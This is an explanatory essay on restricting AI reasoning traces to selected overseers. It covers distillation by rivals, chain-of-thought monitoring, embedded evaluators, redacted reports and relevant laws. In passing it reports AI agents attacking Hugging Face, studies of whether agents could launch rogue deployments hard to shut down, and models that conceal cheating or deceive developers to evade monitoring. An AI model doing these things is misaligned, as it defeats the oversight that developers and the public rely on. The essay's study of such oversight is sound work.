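None of these reports establishes how much of any rival's ability came from copied reasoning. Measuring that directly would require training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS explains that analysts don't have the companies' base models or data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Indirect evidence is ambiguous. CNAS finds Chinese models closer to American ones in science and software than on abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to extract, or just as easily because they concentrated on work that customers pay for. CNAS also argues that such competitive companies would be unlikely to keep copying if they gained nothing from it. This is a good reason to think they gain something, but they might save only some time and money on data they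 could have produced themselves.

The volume of text is a poor guide too. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges Anthropic reported totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of that would be orders of magnitude larger than the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of examples used to train R1. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, and the three companies did not take equal shares. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's examples. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in his newsletter Interconnects, predicted that DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but described Moonshot's and MiniMax's use of Claude as much broader.

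The new defences may provide a rough test. If copying is the core of these companies' work, and the supply of reasoning traces from American models has fallen by nine tenths or more, their next models should improve more slowly. But they may have stored data, found other sources or gained access to more chips. Even a clear slowdown wouldn't isolate the effect of the traces, because the American developers have also banned thousands of accounts, which cuts off answers, code and grades as well as reasoning.

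## Giving the reasoning to selected overseers only

In 2026, autonomous agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its system for monitoring reasoning traces would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Such a system works inside the company and sends the traces to nobody else, so the third premise, that the text reaches people who shouldn't have the capability, fails for internal monitoring. The premise may also fail for other overseers if a developer can show them traces without showing everyone.

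How much each audience can check depends on what it receives:

| Who reads | Full trace | Summary | Reported scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own monitors | Can catch a plan to cheat while the model is carrying it out | Miss whatever the summary leaves out | Learn nothing about the run in front of them |
| Vetted outside evaluators | Can repeat the developer's tests and look for failures it missed | Can question the developer's account but not test it | Can check only whether the figures are consistent |
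| Governments | Can investigate an incident, if they employ people who understand the evidence | Can follow roughly what happened | Can see whether a developer's figures cross its own thresholds |
| The public | Can study the reasoning behind any answer, and train models on it | Can often follow the argument for an answer | Can compare models, if the tests are the same |

Publishing full reasoning traces gives them to rivals and criminals as well as overseers. Developers already show summaries to the public, so the open question is mostly whether outside evaluators and governments should see the full traces.

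### What evaluators have been allowed to see

Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw traces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

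Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish evidence and conclusions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access, and they work in its offices on company equipment.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, involving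 six people for four months. One of its questions is whether a monitor could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its own controls. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | Raw traces and non-public information about monitoring and capabilities | Any non-public information about itself. It could also leave the pilot silently before approving the release of any |
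| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Any non-public information, but it can't veto a report |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | Raw traces from a handful of models, past transcripts and selected alignment tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, flagged behaviour | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

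Google DeepMind has announced no comparable programme in these documents, but Davies and Bearman quote it as saying that it may show outsiders raw traces "to bound latent capabilities" (to estimate the most a model could do) if that is proportionate to a specific purpose.

The evaluators can usually tell the public when a redaction affected their conclusions. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

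Developers also want time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this. A delay makes sense when an assessor finds a way to extract hidden traces, since publishing it early would help people use it. It makes less sense when an assessor finds that a model's traces have become uninformative, because nobody can exploit that in the same way and customers may want to know at once.

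Evaluators may need more than access to traces. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

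### What redaction did to one report

The first large test of Anthropic's arrangement was an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

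The conflict between oversight and proliferation therefore now concerns the evaluator's report rather than the trace. The evaluators saw the sensitive material, but their readers mostly didn't, because evidence that would persuade an expert might also help a competitor.

Readers still learned something they wouldn't have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than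 two".

METR and Anthropic also drew different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outside access is meant to reveal such disagreements, but readers can't judge this one without the evidence behind the private estimate.

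### Five measures that developers could publish

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish regular measurements of five things. They chose these from 21 candidates, scoring each for how informative, verifiable and practical it would be. The scores rest largely on the judgement of two people, who then consulted about ten researchers.

1. **Access and architecture.** Qualified outsiders should be able to read raw traces and check relevant details of the model's design. They need the design because some models can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra has such a design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. An evaluator who saw only the traces of such a model might mistake a partial record for a complete one.
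2. **Naturalness.** A grading model, calibrated against human ratings, scores how easily a person can follow the traces, from 0 for unintelligible to 4 for easy.
3. **Faithfulness.** Several tests check whether the trace matches the computation behind the answer. Testers can plant a hint and see whether the trace acknowledges it, or change the trace and see whether the answer suffers as expected. They can also reword it. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was carrying information that ordinary readers couldn't see.
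4. **Detection.** Developers report what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor in standard tests.
5. **Uplift.** Here the word means how much better a monitor does with the trace than with the model's actions alone. It has nothing to do with what people gain from an AI's help.

One proposal limits raw traces to qualified third parties, such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, because other developers could train on the traces and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer. Scores for naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift carry neither risk, so they can be published. But nobody can reproduce the scores without the traces, so trusting them depends on qualified third parties having access to the traces.

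Davies and Bearman compared the published documents of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with this list. All three companies fully report the fifth measure but only partly report the other four. Davies and Bearman still conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each measure, though for four of them that is true only if partial reporting counts. The companies also use different tests and definitions, so readers can't tell from their figures whose traces are easier to monitor.

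Checking a score takes far fewer traces than a copier would usually want. Suppose a developer reports that 5 per cent of staged attempts at misconduct escape its monitor. An evaluator draws 300 of the attempts at random, reads the traces and counts the escapes. If the report is right, she should find about

$$300 \times 0.05 = 15,$$

and if the true rate is 10 per cent, about 30. She might decide to challenge the developer if she finds 23 or more. An honest developer would then face a challenge about 3 per cent of the time, and one that had halved its true rate would face one more than 90 per cent of the time. She has to draw the sample herself, however. A developer that picked the 300 attempts could leave out the awkward ones.

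### What the law requires

No law in California or New York makes a developer publish reasoning traces. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe and explain each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

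The state receives somewhat more information. Developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer would often discover this by reading a trace, but the report needs only a short, plain statement of what happened.

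New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also calls for a published framework and allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Signatories publish summaries of these documents where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, but can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They also commit to giving enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market,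 including any chains of thought, unless those models are no riskier than ones already assessed.

The code therefore already restricts reasoning traces to selected readers. Its rule on traces covers models on the market, while the voluntary agreements in the United States cover some models that only the developer's staff use. Those internal models matter for oversight because they may be more capable than those on the market, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were the developer's own.

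American measures against distillation are aimed at unauthorised copying. The White House memo of April 2026 also outlines steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign copiers accountable, according to CNAS. The day before the memo's release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter copying. CNAS still described the bill as a proposal in June, and it lapses if both chambers haven't passed it when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill targets unauthorised acquisition by "entities of concern", so it shouldn't stop a developer from showing traces to an evaluator it has approved.

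### Leaks and friendly inspectors

Each additional person who reads a model's reasoning could leak it. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic's worry that information about model designs carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Outsiders also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

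Much of this risk comes from copied files. An evaluator who reads traces on a computer inside the developer's offices can't easily take thousands of them away, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supply the equipment for this. She could still remember a dangerous passage, but a developer can reduce that risk by showing most evaluators only traces from ordinary work and keeping traces about pathogens for the few people who have to check them. Evaluators can limit circulation too. After a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitors, Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while METR gave a redacted version to only some of its own staff (METR, 2026).

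The inspectors' independence is harder to protect. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who works on its premises and decides on every request for more access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close personal ties to the people it assesses, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit.

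METR's account of its pilot supports part of this criticism. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. But it has also published disagreements with Anthropic, and not only in November. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version along the lines its review anticipated. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

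These are real safeguards, but so far the evaluators have mostly reached findings that companies could accept. METR, for example, judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. A developer would have a much stronger motive to choose a lenient evaluator, or to end an agreement, if an unfavourable finding could stop the release of its best model. Letting a regulator choose the evaluators and guarantee their access would prevent both. Keeping the traces on the developer's premises would prevent leaks just as well under such a rule, so developers don't need to choose their own evaluators to protect the traces.

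### People who can't see the evidence

Even when an evaluator is fully independent, everyone else has to take its verdict on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict involves difficult scientific judgements that others should be able to dispute. Publishing the evidence also helps readers tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, and lets companies learn safety methods from one another, since competitors rarely share such details privately.

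She accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its method but left out its prompts and code. For misconduct, though, an evaluator could often withhold the technical work and still quote the sentence in which a model decides to cheat.

Independent researchers lose more than the general public when traces are withheld, because they could use them. Cotra notes that outside scientists have different incentives from company employees, who stand to gain from faster progress. Davies and Bearman would give accredited researchers access, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a narrow choice would exclude people with unfamiliar ideas. A developer could also run researchers' programs on the traces and return only the results. A team could learn this way whether harder questions produce less readable traces, without receiving any text.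 This would be less useful to researchers who don't yet know what to look for and need to browse.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer cannot choose who reads the reasoning of an open-weight model, one whose parameters it has published. Anyone can run the model and read its reasoning trace, or train another model on the trace. CNAS warns that after one Chinese developer copies a model's abilities, others can acquire them by distilling freely from that developer's published models.

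The case for hiding a particular trace weakens once an open model can write an equally good one. A developer gains little secrecy by withholding reasoning about school mathematics, since DeepSeek-R1's has been public since January 2025, but it may gain a lot by withholding the reasoning behind a new kind of cyberattack that no open model can manage. Restricted access therefore protects the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones, and a developer should periodically check which subjects open models have caught up in. It could release its reasoning on those subjects, which would give outside researchers more to work with and give away little that isn't already public.

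### Conduct and answers

Selected readers can check a model's conduct on behalf of everyone because many people use the same model. If an evaluator estimates from a sample that the model conceals cheating in one case out of twenty, she can report that in a sentence. The finding is useful to both a bank and a school that use the model, and neither needs to see the traces. The bank still needs monitors for its own runs, but those can also keep the traces private.

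Checking a sample of a model's answers doesn't show that an answer outside the sample is right. Suppose a town asks a model where to build a flood barrier, and it recommends protecting the east bank of the river. A vetted evaluator can read the trace and report that the model didn't slant its advice to please the mayor. Residents of the west bank will still want to know why their homes matter less. One of them may know about a blocked culvert that the model ignored, or may accept its forecasts but object to valuing houses by their price. The evaluator's assurance that the reasoning was sound wouldn't let them raise either point.

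A clear written argument, with the data and assumptions, would give the people affected by a public decision enough to contest it without seeing the model's reasoning trace. Publishing such an argument about a town's flood defences, for example, endangers nobody. In most public decisions, then, a developer can show the trace only to selected overseers and still explain the decision to the people affected.

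Giving the reasoning only to selected overseers is difficult when the public has to judge a question whose evidence is sensitive. If a laboratory wanted to study a dangerous virus near a town, a published argument might have to leave out the details that determined the risk. The town could appoint its own expert to see them in confidence, so residents would at least have chosen who read them. METR's findings about Anthropic raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to NPR, the findings prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Because of Anthropic's redactions, legislators considering such a law would have to rely largely on METR's word.
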